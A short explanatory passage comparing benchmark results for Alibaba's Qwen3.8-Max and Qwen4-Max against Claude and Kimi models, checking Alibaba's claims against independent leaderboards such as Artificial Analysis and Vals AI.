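That approach worked on GDPval-AA, where only Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Qwen3.8-Max. On the Intelligence Index, The Decoder reports 56 points for Qwen3.8-Max, level with Claude Opus 4.8 and one point behind Kimi K3, which was released three days before Alibaba's July announcement. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports 58 points but also places it behind Kimi K3. Qwen3.8-Max was a strong model, but it was not second only to Claude Fable 5 on these overall scores.

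In November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and said the model had outperformed Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report, mistakenly attributes the claim to Anthropic in its summary line but clearly attributes it to Alibaba in the article itself.

No outside Terminal-Bench score for Qwen4-Max has turned up. Artificial Analysis recommends it as the successor to Qwen3.8-Max but doesn't list it among the top three models in its Terminal-Bench 4.0 results. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Alibaba says Qwen4-Max beat, ranks first there. Either Qwen4-Max scored lower or Artificial Analysis had not yet run it on that test. Alibaba's claim could still be true of other coding benchmarks.

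In Vals AI's October table, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.6 points higher than Claude Fable 5.1, at about a sixth of the cost per attempt. Even if a Qwen4-Max win over Fable 5.1 were confirmed, Qwen4-Max might still trail Opus 5.5 at terminal work.
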